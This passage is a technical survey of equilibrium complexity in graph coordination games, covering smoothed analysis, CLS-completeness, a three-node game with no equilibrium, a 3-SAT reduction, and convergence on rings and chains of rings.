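**Approximate equilibria.** Cai and Daskalakis show that play ends quickly if players switch strategies only when they gain at least ε. If every payoff on a link is at most u in absolute value and each of the n nodes has at most D neighbours, the potential lies between −nDu/2 and nDu/2. Each move raises it by at least ε, so there are at most nDu/ε moves. With 100 nodes, at most five neighbours each, payoffs of at most 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 50,000 moves. At the end, no player can gain ε or more by switching. To guarantee an exact equilibrium, ε must be smaller than any possible gain, and with weights of very different sizes that can again require exponentially many moves.

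### Slightly random weights

The networks that make local search slow depend on precisely chosen weights. *Smoothed analysis* tests whether local search is still slow when those weights change slightly. It measures the running time after an adversary chooses the worst instance and each number in it receives a small random change. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed smoothed analysis to explain why the simplex method for linear programming works well in practice.

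A simple calculation shows why this helps. Suppose the link weights in local Max-Cut are random numbers between 0 and 1 whose probability density is at most φ, so a smaller φ means more noise. A node's gain from switching is a sum of its link weights, each with a plus or minus sign. For any fixed choice of signs, the chance that the gain lies between 0 and ε is at most φε. Each of the n nodes has at most 2^Δ choices of signs, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours, so the chance that some profitable move gains less than ε is at most n·2^Δ·φ·ε. If there is no such move, every profitable move adds at least ε to the cut, whose weight is at most |E|, so no sequence has more than |E|/ε moves. Setting n·2^Δ·φ·ε to 1% gives a limit of 100·φ·2^Δ·n·|E| moves, which holds with at least 99% probability for every starting cut and every order of moves.

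For a fixed level of noise, this limit is polynomial if Δ grows no faster than log n. Giannakopoulos and colleagues prove a similar bound of order 2^Δ·n·|E|² for the *expected* number of moves. It improves on an earlier bound by Elsässer and Tscheuschner, who showed that normally distributed noise makes local Max-Cut easy on networks where Δ grows this slowly.

The calculation also works for weighted colour matching. When a node switches, each neighbour has the node's old colour, its new colour or neither, so there are 3^Δ cases instead of 2^Δ. Without bonuses, the number of colours does not affect the limit. Matching with three or more colours is therefore easy on networks with few neighbours per node and slightly random weights, even if it turns out to be PLS-complete in general.

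Networks with many neighbours per node require a finer analysis, because 2^Δ is then exponential. Boodaghians and colleagues study network coordination games in which every payoff in every table receives independent noise and each player has a constant number of options. With high probability, any order of profitable moves reaches an equilibrium in

- polynomial time if every player is linked to every other;
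- *quasi-polynomial* time on any network, which means roughly n raised to a power of log n, more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

For two options, Boodaghians and colleagues also show how to translate a game into local Max-Cut in a way that preserves the randomness of the payoffs, so a result on local Max-Cut by Bibaksereshkeh, Carlson and Chandrasekaran gives an O(n⁸)-time method. For more options, the translation leads to a version of local Max-Cut in which two nodes may switch together, and they left open whether noise makes that version polynomial. *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (2023) shows that noise does not guarantee polynomial time when up to three nodes may switch together.

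Giannakopoulos and colleagues later obtained polynomial bounds for network coordination games when each player has a constant number of neighbours and any number of options, or when each player has O(log n) neighbours and a constant number of options.

### Mixed equilibria

PLS-completeness applies to finding a pure equilibrium, and finding a mixed one can be much easier. In the game that Cai and Daskalakis built from local Max-Cut, it is a mixed equilibrium for every node to toss a fair coin. Each option then gives a node an expected payoff of half the total weight of its links, so no node can gain by changing its probabilities.

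Finding a mixed equilibrium of a network coordination game belongs to both PLS and the class *PPAD*. PPAD contains search problems for which a solution is proved to exist by following a path through a very large graph to its end. Finding a mixed equilibrium of an arbitrary game is among its hardest problems. Cai and Daskalakis took membership in both classes as a sign that a fast method might exist. They also showed that the problem becomes PPAD-complete if some links are *zero-sum*, meaning that one end gains what the other loses. A one-way link is an equal mixture of a coordination link and a zero-sum link.

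In 2011, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou introduced a class for problems of this kind called *continuous local search*, or *CLS*. A problem in CLS supplies a rule f that moves each point of a box to another point, and a score p that the rule is meant to lower. Both must change gradually. A typical rule is a step of gradient descent, which moves a point slightly downhill. The task is to find a point x where the rule lowers the score by no more than a given ε, so that p(f(x)) ≥ p(x) − ε. Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani later proved that CLS contains exactly the problems that are in both PLS and PPAD.

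Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a network coordination game is CLS-complete when either a mixed or a pure equilibrium is accepted. This holds even if every player has only two options. A polynomial-time method would make every problem in CLS solvable in polynomial time, which would surprise most researchers. Pavel Hubáček and Eylon Yogev have shown that some problems in the class are hard under standard cryptographic assumptions.

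### The potential as a polynomial

Let x_i be the probability that player i chooses option 1. The potential is then the expected payoff from all links, with each link counted once:

Φ(x) is the sum over all links i–j of [(1 − x_i)(1 − x_j)·A(0,0) + (1 − x_i)x_j·A(0,1) + x_i(1 − x_j)·A(1,0) + x_i x_j·A(1,1)].

This function is *bilinear*, which here means it may contain products of two different variables but no squares, because no player is linked to itself. The coefficient of x_i x_j is κ, which also distinguishes matching links from mismatching ones.

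The slope of Φ in the direction of x_i is player i's gain from choosing 1 instead of 0. A choice of probabilities is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when, for every player, the slope is zero or negative if x_i = 0, zero or positive if x_i = 1, and zero if x_i lies in between. These are the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions* for a maximum, so finding a Nash equilibrium means finding a KKT point of Φ, a bilinear polynomial.

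### The two-copy argument

Anagnostides and colleagues start from the problem of finding a KKT point when minimizing a quadratic polynomial p over a box, which Fearnley and colleagues had shown to be CLS-complete. The polynomial may contain squared terms, and the difficulty is removing them.

The obvious approach, which uses two copies x and y of each variable z and replaces z² with xy, can create KKT points where the copies disagree. Take p(z) = ½z² − ¼z, whose only KKT point is z = ¼. The two-copy version is P(x, y) = xy − ¼(x + y), which equals 2p(z) when x = y = z. But P also has a KKT point at x = 1, y = 0, where the average of the copies is ½, not ¼. Such disagreement is unavoidable because a bilinear polynomial on a box always has a minimum at a corner, while the solution of the original problem may lie strictly inside.

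Anagnostides and colleagues therefore add a second way to find a solution. They place a fine grid on the box and look for a grid point at which no step to a neighbouring grid point lowers p. Such a point is close enough to a KKT point that an exact one can be computed from it. This search is in PLS, so Schäffer and Yannakakis's reduction translates it into local Max-Cut. The result is a bilinear polynomial h in 0/1 variables, and each of its local minima gives a solution to the original problem.

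The final construction joins the two parts. For each variable q of h, it has a block containing two copies of all the original variables and two *control variables*, s_q and s′_q, between 0 and 1. One term of the combined polynomial forces s_q = s′_q at every KKT point. The other terms are arranged so that, when the controls are equal, their slope is ½R_q, and the quantity R_q also appears in the slopes for the two copies.

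- Some control lies strictly between 0 and 1. Its slope must then be zero, so R_q = 0. With R_q gone, the slopes for the copies push the larger copy of each variable down relative to the smaller one. The copies must therefore agree, and their common value is a KKT point of p.
- Every control is 0 or 1. The coefficients of h are whole numbers, so at these values the slope of h in each variable is a whole number too. R_q differs from this slope by less than 1 and therefore cannot have the opposite sign. The KKT conditions on the controls then imply that changing any one variable of h cannot lower h. The controls form a local minimum of h, which again gives a solution.

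Either way, every KKT point of the combined polynomial leads to a KKT point of p. The last step turns the polynomial into a game. A term w·z_i z_j becomes a link with payoff −w if both players choose 1 and 0 otherwise. A term β·z_i becomes a link to one additional player, with payoff −β if player i chooses 1 and 0 otherwise, whatever the additional player does. The signs change because the original problem is a minimization, while the game's potential is maximized. Adding constants and dividing by a common factor puts all payoffs between 0 and 1 without changing the equilibria.

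Anagnostides and colleagues then translate network coordination games into a traffic model in which each road's delay is proportional to the number of its users. Finding a Nash equilibrium of that model is therefore also CLS-complete.

### Why two-colour matching stays easy

This construction produces a game with both positive-κ and negative-κ links. A product term with a positive coefficient becomes a link with negative κ, which rewards mismatching, and every link of the local Max-Cut instance inside h is of this kind. Normalizing the payoffs to the range from 0 to 1 does not change the sign of κ on any link.

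In a two-colour matching game with positive weights, κ is positive on every link, so the two-phase procedure finds a pure equilibrium in O(n + |E|) steps, whatever the bonuses and colour lists. A pure equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the sense of the theorem, so finding a Nash equilibrium is easy for these games, although it is CLS-complete in general.

With three or more colours and positive weights, finding a mixed equilibrium is still in CLS, because these games are network coordination games. The theorem does not settle whether the problem is CLS-complete, because its proof needs links that reward mismatching in patterns that three colour lists cannot always reproduce. For example, four players who all want to differ from one another cannot be divided into three classes without putting two linked players in the same class.

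## One-way links: games with no equilibrium and the NP-completeness proof

With one-way links and three or more colours, a coordination game may have no equilibrium, and deciding whether it has one is NP-complete. Krzysztof Apt, Sunil Simon and Dominik Wojtczak proved both results. Apt and colleagues presented them at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University in June 2015 and published a longer treatment in *Mathematics of Operations Research* in 2022. The similarly titled work by Apt, Simon, de Keijzer, Rahn and Schäfer concerns two-way links, where an equilibrium always exists.

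### Three nodes without an equilibrium

The smallest example is a one-way ring, 1→2→3→1. Every link has weight 2, and each node has a bonus of 1 for one of its two colours.

| Node | Colour list | Bonus of 1 for | Gains from matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a, b} | a | node 3, possible only on b |
| 2 | {a, c} | c | node 1, possible only on a |
| 3 | {b, c} | b | node 2, possible only on c |

A node earns 2 if it matches its predecessor, 1 if it picks its bonus colour and 0 otherwise. It can never do both, because its predecessor cannot choose its bonus colour. Its best response is therefore to match when it can and to take the bonus when it can't. There are eight colourings:

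| Colours of nodes 1, 2, 3 | Payoffs | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|
| (a,a,b) | 1, 2, 1 | node 1, from 1 to 2 |
| (b,a,b) | 2, 0, 1 | node 2, from 0 to 1 |
| (b,c,b) | 2, 1, 1 | node 3, from 1 to 2 |
| (b,c,c) | 0, 1, 2 | node 1, from 0 to 1 |
| (a,c,c) | 1, 1, 2 | node 2, from 1 to 2 |
| (a,a,c) | 1, 2, 0 | node 3, from 0 to 1 |
| (a,c,b) | 1, 1, 1 | every node, from 1 to 2 |
| (b,a,c) | 0, 0, 0 | every node, from 0 to 1 |

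In every row at least one node gains by switching, so the game has no equilibrium. In each of the first six rows exactly one node gains, and its switch leads to the next row, or from the sixth row back to the first. Any single switch from either of the last two colourings leads into this cycle, so every improvement path goes on forever.

Cutting the ring open shows why. Take a node u with the list {a, b} and connect it through nodes like 2 and 3 to a new node like 1, forming the line u→2→3→1′. If u has a, the best responses along the line are a, b and b. If u has b, they are c, c and a. The last node always takes the opposite colour to u, so the line works as an inverter. Closing the ring makes u and 1′ the same node, which would then need a colour opposite to its own.

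The example needs both its link weights and its bonuses. If the links had weight 1, matching would add no more to a node's payoff than the bonus does, and (a,a,b) would be an equilibrium. Without the bonuses, (a,a,c) would be an equilibrium, because nodes 1 and 3 would get a payoff of 0 with either colour.

Every game with two nodes has an equilibrium. If each node has a link to the other, dividing each node's payoffs by the weight of its incoming link makes a match worth 1 to both, so the game has a potential and therefore an equilibrium. If there is only one link, the node without an incoming link picks its best colour and the other responds. Every game with two colours also has an equilibrium, by the two-phase procedure. On a one-way ring of any length, an equilibrium always exists if at most two nodes have bonuses or at most two links have a weight other than 1.

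### Nine nodes without weights or bonuses

The three-node game is a compressed version of an earlier nine-node example in which every link has weight 1 and there are no bonuses. Apt and colleagues explained the compression in the conclusions of their conference paper, and Simon and Wojtczak (2016) wrote out the three-node game in full in *Efficient Local Search in Coordination Games on Graphs*.

The larger game keeps nodes 1, 2 and 3, their lists and the ring, and adds two kinds of node:

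- *Copying nodes* replace the extra weight. Node 4 has the same list as node 1 and sits on a second route, 1→4→2. Node 5 does the same between nodes 2 and 3, and node 6 between nodes 3 and 1.
- *Single-colour nodes* replace the bonuses. Node 7 can choose only a and has a link to node 1, node 8 can choose only c and has a link to node 2, and node 9 can choose only b and has a link to node 3.

Node 4's only neighbour is node 1, so in any equilibrium it has node 1's colour. Node 2 then earns 2 by matching node 1, once through the direct link and once through node 4, and it can always earn 1 by matching node 8. The same applies around the ring. The nine-node game has 64 colourings, but only the eight in which nodes 4, 5 and 6 copy their predecessors could be equilibria. These are the eight rows of the table.

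The same device works for any whole-number weight. A link i→j of weight w can be replaced by w extra nodes, each with i's list, one link from i and one link to j. In an equilibrium all of them have i's colour, so j earns w by choosing that colour. The extra nodes don't affect i because none of their links point to it. A weight of one billion would take a billion nodes, so the replacement is practical only when weights are small. The proof below uses no weight above 4.

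### From formulas to games

The proof starts from *3-SAT*, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas whose variables can be true or false. A *literal* is a variable or its negation, a *clause* is three literals joined by "or", and a formula is one or more clauses joined by "and". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Apt and colleagues translate each formula into a game that has an equilibrium exactly when such an assignment exists.

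The game uses five colours: a, b and c from the ring, and T and F for true and false. It has these parts:

1. **Variable nodes.** Each variable x_j gets a node X_j with the list {T, F} and no incoming links.
2. **Clause rings.** Each clause gets a ring A→B→C→A with one node for each literal. The lists are {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}, as before, but each node also has one extra colour, which is T if its literal is a plain variable and F if it is a negated one.
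3. **Sure payoffs.** Single-colour nodes with links of weight 2 guarantee node A a payoff of 2 from a, node B a payoff of 2 from c, and node C a payoff of 2 from b.
4. **Ring links.** Each ring node has a direct link of weight 1 to the next and a second route through a copying node, whose outgoing link has weight 2. The copying nodes have a, b and c on their lists as before, but not T or F. Matching the predecessor therefore pays 3 on a, b or c, but only 1 on T or F.
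5. **Variable links.** Each ring node has an incoming link of weight 4 from the node of the variable in its literal.

A single link of weight 3 would be simpler than the copying nodes, but a clause of three plain variables would then have T on all three lists. Its ring nodes could all choose T and earn 3 each, even if all three variables were false. Leaving T and F off the copying nodes' lists prevents this.

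### Why the two questions have the same answer

**If the game has an equilibrium, the formula can be made true.** Suppose an equilibrium has a clause in which no ring node matches its variable node. Each ring node then gets at most 1 from T or F and 2 from its sure colour, so no ring node has T or F. The copying nodes therefore match their predecessors, which leaves the three-node game again, with payoffs of 3 for matching and 2 for the sure colour instead of 2 and 1. That game has no equilibrium, so at least one ring node in every clause must match its variable node. The only colour available to both nodes is the one that makes the literal true, so reading the variable nodes' colours as truth values makes every clause true.

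**If the formula can be made true, the game has an equilibrium.** Give the variable nodes the colours of an assignment that makes every clause true. They have no incoming links, so they have no reason to switch. A ring node whose literal is true gets a payoff of at least 4 from its T or F. Its other colours give at most 3, so it keeps that choice whatever the rest of its ring does. Every clause has at least one such node, so the dependencies among the other nodes in its ring don't form a cycle. Starting just after that node, let each copying node and ring node in turn pick a best response to the colours already chosen. No earlier choice depends on a later one, except at nodes with true literals, which keep their colours anyway. The result is an equilibrium.

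Since the problem is in NP, the translation makes it NP-complete.

### A formula with two clauses

Apt and colleagues illustrate the construction with the formula

(not x₂ or x₃ or x₁) and (x₄ or not x₅ or not x₃).

The ring nodes of the first clause are A₁, B₁ and C₁, in the order of its literals, and those of the second are A₂, B₂ and C₂.

Suppose that x₂, x₃ and x₅ are true and x₁ and x₄ are false. The first clause is true because of x₃, but all three literals of the second are false. Its ring nodes earn at most 1 from T or F, so they keep going around the six-step circle. Changing x₅ to false makes "not x₅" true and gives B₂ a payoff of 4 from F. The game then has the following equilibrium, in which the copying node after each B has a:

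| Node | Literal | Payoff from each colour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B₁ | x₃, true | a: 0, c: 2, T: 4 | T |
| C₁ | x₁, false | b: 2, c: 0, T: 1 | b |
| A₁ | not x₂, false | a: 2, b: 3, F: 0 | b |
| B₂ | not x₅, true | a: 0, c: 2, F: 4 | F |
| C₂ | not x₃, false | b: 2, c: 0, F: 1 | b |
| A₂ | x₄, false | a: 2, b: 3, T: 0 | b |

The players would not make the change to x₅ themselves, because node X₅ earns nothing with either colour and so never gains by switching. If X₅ starts with T and the other variable nodes start as above, improvement moves go on forever, although an equilibrium exists.

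With three variables, there are eight possible clauses that use each variable once. Every assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false, so a formula that contains all eight is false under every assignment, and the corresponding game has no equilibrium.

### Removing the weights

The last step replaces every link of weight 2 or 4 with extra nodes. For each clause this gives

- 9 original nodes: three in the ring, three copying nodes and three single-colour nodes;
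- 12 extra nodes for the variable links, 6 for the links from the copying nodes and 6 for the links from the single-colour nodes.

The game has 33 nodes and 54 links per clause, plus one node per variable, so its size grows in proportion to the formula's and a computer can construct it quickly. All links have weight 1, and no node has a bonus. No list has more than three colours, and no node has more than nine incoming links. The problem is therefore hard even for networks with all these restrictions.

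The same translation shows that deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is NP-complete, because the equilibrium it builds from a satisfiable formula is also strong.

In these games, it is hard to decide whether every node can be satisfied, but easy to satisfy nearly all of them. Given any truth assignment, we can settle the rings of the true clauses as above and colour the ring of each false clause (a,a,b), with the copying nodes following, so that only node A would gain by switching. At most one node in 33 is then dissatisfied. Every false clause leaves at least one dissatisfied node among its 33, so the smallest possible number of dissatisfied nodes equals the smallest possible number of false clauses.

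### Polymatrix games

A coordination game on a graph is a polymatrix game in which player i gets a payoff of 1 from player j if there is a link from j to i and their colours match, and 0 otherwise. Simon and Apt had already shown that deciding whether a polymatrix game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete. The translation from 3-SAT gives the stronger result that the problem is *strongly* NP-complete, meaning it stays NP-complete even when all the numbers in the input are small.

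The distinction matters because some NP-complete problems are hard only when their numbers are large. One is splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. A simple method solves it in a number of steps that grows with the sum, so it is fast when the numbers are small. The proof for polymatrix games uses only payoffs of 0 and 1, so no such method can exist for their pure equilibria unless every problem in NP has a fast method. By contrast, the PLS-completeness results for two-way links depend on large weights.

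The conference version of this argument mistakenly gives every player in the polymatrix game the full set of colours, so all players choosing the same colour would always be an equilibrium. Apt and colleagues correct this in the journal version by letting each player choose only from its own list.

The NP-completeness result holds whether or not the weights are fractions. Multiplying all weights by a common denominator turns them into whole numbers without changing which colourings are equilibria, and the length of these numbers stays polynomial in the size of the input.

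### Other games in which players have few neighbours

In 2005, Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello proved that deciding whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists is NP-complete for *graphical games*, in which a player's payoff depends only on its own choice and those of its neighbours. This holds even if no player has more than three neighbours or more than three options. But graphical games allow any payoff for each combination of these choices, whereas a player in a coordination game on a graph only counts the neighbours that make the same choice. Apt and colleagues proved in 2015 that the problem is still hard under this restriction.

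One result appears to tie hardness to the number of options. *Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) studies graphical games in which every player has the same number of options, m. It requires m to be at least e(Δ² + 1), where e ≈ 2.718 and Δ is the largest number of neighbours any player has. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists in these games is easy if m is at most 27 and NP-complete if m is 28 or more.

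The jump comes from the number of neighbours a player can have. A player can have three neighbours only if m, the number of options, is at least 10e, or about 27.2. With 27 or fewer options, each player therefore has at most two neighbours, so the network consists of lines, rings and isolated players, and a computer can solve the game by working along each piece. With 28 or more options, players can have three neighbours, and the hard games of Gottlob and his co-authors fit into the class once each option has enough identical copies.

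Ahunbay and colleagues also study a weaker requirement, the *no-worst-response* outcome, in which no player chooses an option that is strictly worse than all its others. Every game in the class just described has such an outcome, and a randomized method finds one quickly. But for games in general, deciding whether one exists is as hard as deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists. Some coordination games on graphs have no such outcome. One is the three-node game, where every node has two colours and is never indifferent between them, so avoiding the worse colour is the same as choosing the better one.

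They also consider requiring best responses from only some of the players. In general games with m options per player, the problem is NP-hard for any required share above 1/m. This limit is much stricter than in the games built from 3-SAT formulas, where at least 32 of every 33 nodes are easy to satisfy and the difficulty lies only in satisfying the rest.

### Mixed equilibria and the PPAD conjecture

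The three-node game has a mixed equilibrium in which every node chooses each of its two colours with probability 1/2. Node 1 earns 1 from a, and from b it earns 2 if node 3 has b and nothing otherwise, so it is indifferent only when node 3 chooses b half the time. The same calculation applies to the other two nodes. Each node earns 1 on average, and none can gain by changing its probabilities. This is the only mixed equilibrium, because if one node chose a colour for certain, its successors would too, and the game has no pure equilibrium.

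Apt and colleagues conjecture that finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-hard in coordination games with one-way links, which would make it as hard as finding one in an arbitrary game. They note that PPAD-hardness was already known for several restricted classes of polymatrix games, but they expect a proof for coordination games to be very challenging because of the special structure of the payoffs.

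No published proof or refutation seems to have appeared by December 2026. The CLS-completeness theorem of Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan does not settle the matter because it covers only games in which both ends of a link get the same payoff. The nearest result for one-way networks concerns a different game. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (2025) uses a 2024 theorem by Do Dinh and Hollender, which shows that finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-hard in public goods games on directed networks, even if no node has more than two outgoing links. In those games, a neighbour's contribution makes a player's own less worthwhile because the player can benefit from the neighbour's good, whereas in coordination games a neighbour's choice of a colour makes that colour more attractive.

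The inverter shows that colour lists can get around this difference, and it suggests a proof for games with weights. In 2022, Argyrios Deligkas, John Fearnley, Alexandros Hollender and Themistoklis Melissourgos proved that a problem about circuits is PPAD-complete. The wires in these circuits carry 0, 1 or an undefined value, and the task is to find values that are consistent with every gate. Three kinds of gate are enough, and coordination games can imitate each of them if a stands for 0, b for 1 and a random choice between them for "undefined":

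- **NOT.** The inverter does this.
- **OR.** A node with the list {a, b} has links of weight 1 from two inputs and a bonus of 1 for b. It chooses b if either input has b for certain, and a if both have a for certain.
- **Splitter.** This gate has two outputs, which must repeat a defined input and must never both be undefined. Two nodes with the list {a, b} each have a link of weight 2 from the input. One has a bonus of 1 for b and chooses b when the input's probability of b is above ¼. The other has a bonus of 1 for a and chooses b only when that probability is above ¾. They can't both be indifferent at once.

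A mixed equilibrium of the combined game then gives a solution to the circuit problem, so the conjecture should hold when links may have weights. Single-colour nodes with weighted links can replace the bonuses, so the argument does not depend on allowing bonuses in the game.

The argument does not extend to networks where every link has weight 1. Copying nodes can replace weights in a pure equilibrium, but they do not reproduce random choices. If a node chooses option *a* 60% of the time, its copying node's best response is to choose *a* every time. The splitter depends on the input's exact probability, so it needs a link with an actual weight.

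## One-way links: networks where an equilibrium can be found quickly

Every game without an equilibrium in the previous section contains a loop of influence, in which each node reacts to the one before it and the first reacts to the last. Networks with no such loops, or only simple ones, usually have an equilibrium, and the nodes reach it in few moves if they move in the right order.

### Networks without cycles

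A network is *acyclic* if no sequence of one-way links leads from a node back to itself. One can then number the nodes so that every link runs from a lower number to a higher one. Each node's payoff depends only on its own colour and those of lower-numbered nodes. If each node moves once in this order, switching to a best response if it is not already playing one, the result is an equilibrium, because later moves don't change the payoffs of earlier nodes. This holds for any weights, bonuses and number of colours.

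Apt and colleagues put the limit at n − 1 moves, which is right without bonuses because node 1 earns 0 with every colour and never moves. If node 1 has a bonus for a colour other than its current one, it has to move too, and the limit is n. Finding the order and all the best responses takes O(nl + |E|) steps, where l is the number of colours.

Every other order of moves also ends. If the payoffs are listed in the order of the numbering, a move by node j raises the j-th payoff and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so the list always moves forward in dictionary order and never returns to an earlier value. A bad order can take many more moves, however. On a line 1→2→...→n whose nodes start with a, b, a, b and so on, if the nodes move in order, those with b switch to a, which takes 50 moves for 100 nodes. If instead node n moves first, then nodes n − 1 and n, then the last three, and so on,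 each copying its predecessor, the process takes 1 + 2 + ... + (n − 1) moves, or 4,950 for 100 nodes.

In an acyclic network, every equilibrium is also a strong equilibrium. Suppose the members of a group could all gain by changing colours together from an equilibrium. Each member must have a neighbour in the group that switches to the same colour, since otherwise it could have gained alone. Following the links backwards through these neighbours leads to a node already visited, so the group contains a cycle, which is impossible in an acyclic network.

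Any network with one-way links divides into *strongly connected parts*, the largest sets of nodes in which every node can reach every other along the links. The links between parts form no cycles, so one can settle the parts in order. The colours of earlier parts are then fixed and affect later parts only as bonuses. The remaining question is which strongly connected parts always have an equilibrium when their nodes have bonuses.

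### A single ring

The simplest such part with one-way links is a ring 1→2→...→n→1 with n of at least 3. Without bonuses, each node wants to match its predecessor if it can and is otherwise indifferent. Apt and colleagues let the nodes take turns in the direction of the links:

1. Nodes 1 to n − 1 move in order, each to a best response if it does not have one. A switch affects only the next node, whose turn is still to come, so only node n can be dissatisfied afterwards.
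2. If node n is dissatisfied, it switches to some colour c. Node 1 may then want to copy c, then node 2, and so on. This wave stops at the first node that already has c or cannot choose it.

The wave takes at most n moves, because if it reaches node n − 1, node n already has c. With the n − 1 moves of the first stage, the total is at most 2n − 1 for any weights.

The same bound holds if only node n has bonuses. If c comes all the way round to node n, the node gains a match on top of the payoff that made it choose c. But Apt and colleagues give a ring with its only bonus at node n − 2, and the same procedure takes 3n − 5 moves on it. With 100 nodes, that is 295 moves instead of at most 199.

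A bad order of moves can keep the nodes of a ring switching colours forever. If the nodes share the colours a and b and start with (a,b,...,b), the lone a can travel all the way round in 2n moves, just as the lone blue did on the ring of three. Under the turn-taking procedure, node 1 moves first and switches to b, which produces a consensus at once.

### How many weights and bonuses a ring can take

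| Ring | Limit on moves in a suitable order |
|---|---|
| any weights, bonuses at one node at most | 2n − 1 |
| any bonuses, at most one link with a weight other than 1 | 3n − 1 |
| any weights, bonuses at two nodes | 3n |
| any bonuses, two links with weights other than 1 | 4n − 1 |
| bonuses at three nodes and three links with weights other than 1 | an equilibrium may not exist |

In the cases with a limit, a computer finds an equilibrium in O(nl) steps.

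If all links have weight 1, any number of nodes may have bonuses, because bonuses are whole numbers. A node gains 1 by matching its predecessor's colour. If that colour's bonus is one below the node's highest, matching ties with taking the highest bonus, and if the gap is larger, matching is worse. So a node always has a best response among the colours with its highest bonus. Once every node has moved to such a colour, a node switches again only to match its predecessor on another colour with the same bonus, and a single wave of switches then ends the process.

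This argument fails for fractional bonuses. Halving all payoffs in the three-node game without an equilibrium gives a ring with links of weight 1 and bonuses of ½, which also has no equilibrium.

When two nodes have bonuses and the weights are arbitrary, the proof follows the moves of those two nodes. In each move, the node either copies its predecessor or takes a colour with its highest bonus. If one of them switches to c and the other then copies c, the colour keeps spreading until it reaches a node that already has c or cannot choose it, and play ends. Three bonus moves in a row are impossible, because the node making the third would already have its highest bonus and gain nothing. After the first round, the longest possible sequence is therefore copy, bonus, bonus, copy. This takes at most 2n moves, so the total including the first round is at most 3n.

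With a third bonus node, a copied colour might not get back to where it started. In the three-node game, node 2 takes its bonus colour c and node 3 copies it, but node 1 cannot choose c and goes back to its own bonus colour a, which starts a new wave. One can make the ring longer by inserting nodes between any two nodes of this game, each with its predecessor's list and an incoming link of weight 1. The inserted nodes copy their predecessors in any equilibrium, so the longer ring has no equilibrium either.

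Apt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if all links have weight 1 and every strongly connected part is a ring or a single node, players can reach a strong equilibrium from any starting point through a suitable series of moves, some of which may be made by a whole ring at once. On a single ring, any group that can gain by jointly leaving an equilibrium must include every node. Apt and colleagues later showed that one such joint move is enough to reach a strong equilibrium.

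### Chains of rings

In an *open chain*, m rings of v nodes each lie in a row, and each ring shares one node with the next. Suppose all links have weight 1 and there are no bonuses. The shared nodes have two incoming links and all others have one.

Apt and colleagues always repair the first ring that contains a dissatisfied node. They treat the links from neighbouring rings as bonuses of 1, so the ring has bonuses at no more than two nodes. Settling it then takes at most 3v moves. These moves can leave a node in the previous ring dissatisfied, so the procedure may move back and forth along the chain.

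It still makes progress, because a node with two incoming links of weight 1 cannot do better once it matches either neighbour. It earns 2 if the neighbours have the same colour, and otherwise 1 is the most it can get. Suppose the rings up to a certain point have settled, and the node shared by the last settled ring and the next ring matches its predecessor in the settled ring. That node will stay satisfied whatever happens further along, so no node in the settled rings has to change colour again. Apt and colleagues combine the position of the last such shared node with the length of the settled stretch into a measure that rises with every repair and takes at most m³ values. The limit is therefore 3vm³ moves, or 3,750 for five rings of ten nodes (46 nodes in all).

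Simon and Wojtczak studied several related shapes in 2016. One is a *closed chain*, in which the last ring also shares a node with the first. Another is a single ring divided into two stretches, with extra links that run only from the first stretch to the second.

| Network | Order of the limit on moves |
|---|---|
| closed chain of m rings with v nodes each | vm² |
| open chain with weights | vm³ |
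| closed chain with weights | an equilibrium may not exist |
| ring of n nodes with extra links from a stretch of k nodes to the rest | n(n − k) |
| the same, with bonuses | kn(n − k) |
| the same without bonuses, with weights on ring links inside the second stretch | an equilibrium may not exist |

A closed chain of only three rings, each with three nodes and one link of weight 2, can lack an equilibrium. The rule that extra links between the stretches run only one way is also necessary. Simon and Wojtczak take the nine-node game from the previous section and add the links 6→7, 4→8 and 5→9. All nine nodes now lie on one ring, 1→4→8→2→5→9→3→6→7→1, but the new links join nodes with no colour in common, so the game still has no equilibrium.

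In 2019, Apt and colleagues said the rigorous proofs for weighted chains, closed chains and rings with extra links were long and involved, and that they planned to publish them separately.

### Weak acyclicity

A game is *weakly acyclic* if, from every colouring, at least one improvement path ends. Peyton Young introduced the idea in 1993. On two-way networks and acyclic ones, all improvement paths end. On rings and chains of rings, some go on forever, but at least one from every colouring ends. The two-phase procedure shows that every two-colour game is also weakly acyclic.

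In a weakly acyclic game, players can reach an equilibrium without anyone planning the order of moves. Simon and Wojtczak point out that a random order reaches one with probability 1 if every profitable move always has at least some fixed positive chance of being next. From any state, there is a finite path of profitable moves to an equilibrium, and the players have at least some minimum chance of following it. If they leave the path, they get another chance from wherever they end up. This argument doesn't show that they reach an equilibrium quickly.

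On a one-way ring, random moves reach an equilibrium quickly. Suppose every node can choose a or b, k neighbouring nodes have a, and the rest have b. Only two nodes can gain by switching. If the first node of the a-block switches, the block gets shorter, and if the first node after the block switches, it gets longer. When both are equally likely to move, the length of the block follows a fair random walk that stops at 0 or n, which takes k(n − k) moves on average. A single a, which can circle the ring forever under some orders of moves, leads to an equilibrium after an average of n − 1 random moves.

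### Three equilibria that no sequence of moves reaches

A game can have an equilibrium without being weakly acyclic. One of the games built from logical formulas in the previous section is an example, but its nodes have different lists and some have no incoming links. Apt and colleagues found another in which every node has the same list, {a, b, c}, and can reach every other node along the links. The three consensuses are therefore strong equilibria.

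The network has twelve nodes. Three of them form the one-way ring 1→2→3→1, with links of weight 2. Three *hubs* start with colours a, b and c respectively. Each of the six *supporters* has two two-way links of equal weight, one to a hub and one to a ring node, and starts with its hub's colour. Each hub has one supporter whose links have weight 3 and one whose links have weight 2.

Each hub matches both its supporters and earns 5, the most it can ever get, so it will not move, even as part of a group. A supporter already matches its hub. It could gain only by switching to a colour that both its neighbours have, and its hub never changes colour. Only the ring nodes can move, and they get these payoffs from their supporters:

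| Node | a | b | c | Can gain 2 more by matching |
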